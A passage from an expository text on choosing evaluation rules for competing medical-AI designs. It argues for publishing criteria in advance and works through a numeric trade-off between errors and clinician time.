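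An evaluator who went back to relative accuracy alone would still have this freedom, because they could choose the cases, the measure of loss and the people who serve as the baseline. Raji and Liu point out that even the cut-off for calling a case high-risk can change the result of an experiment, because it affects how many warnings people see. Choosing a single criterion also favours any design that does well on it.

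Choosing the rule before seeing the results would be better, as researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial did when they set a limit for the acceptable rise in interval cancers. The hospital could publish its measures, minimums and values in advance, then report every result, including those that count against the design it chooses. If the rule had an absurd consequence, such as rejecting an excellent design for missing a limit by a tenth of a point, the hospital could change it but would have to explain why.

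The hospital could also combine several methods in a fixed order. Suppose it decides in advance to exclude any design with a worst-group error above 12% and to compare the rest by errors and staff time. The error limit excludes A. For every 1,000 scans, B makes 10 fewer errors than C but takes 50 more hours, so it prevents 0.2 errors for each extra hour. If the hospital values an hour of clinician time at 0.1 errors, B is better by the equivalent of 5 errors. If it values an hour at 0.3 errors, C is better by the same amount.

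Publishing all the figures would let others check how much the choice depends on these values. A patient group might accept the value of 0.1 errors per hour but object that the comparison ignores C's slightly lower worst-group error. The hospital could reply that B is still better unless that one-point difference is worth more than 5 errors per 1,000 scans. If the two sides still disagreed, it would be about how much that difference is worth.
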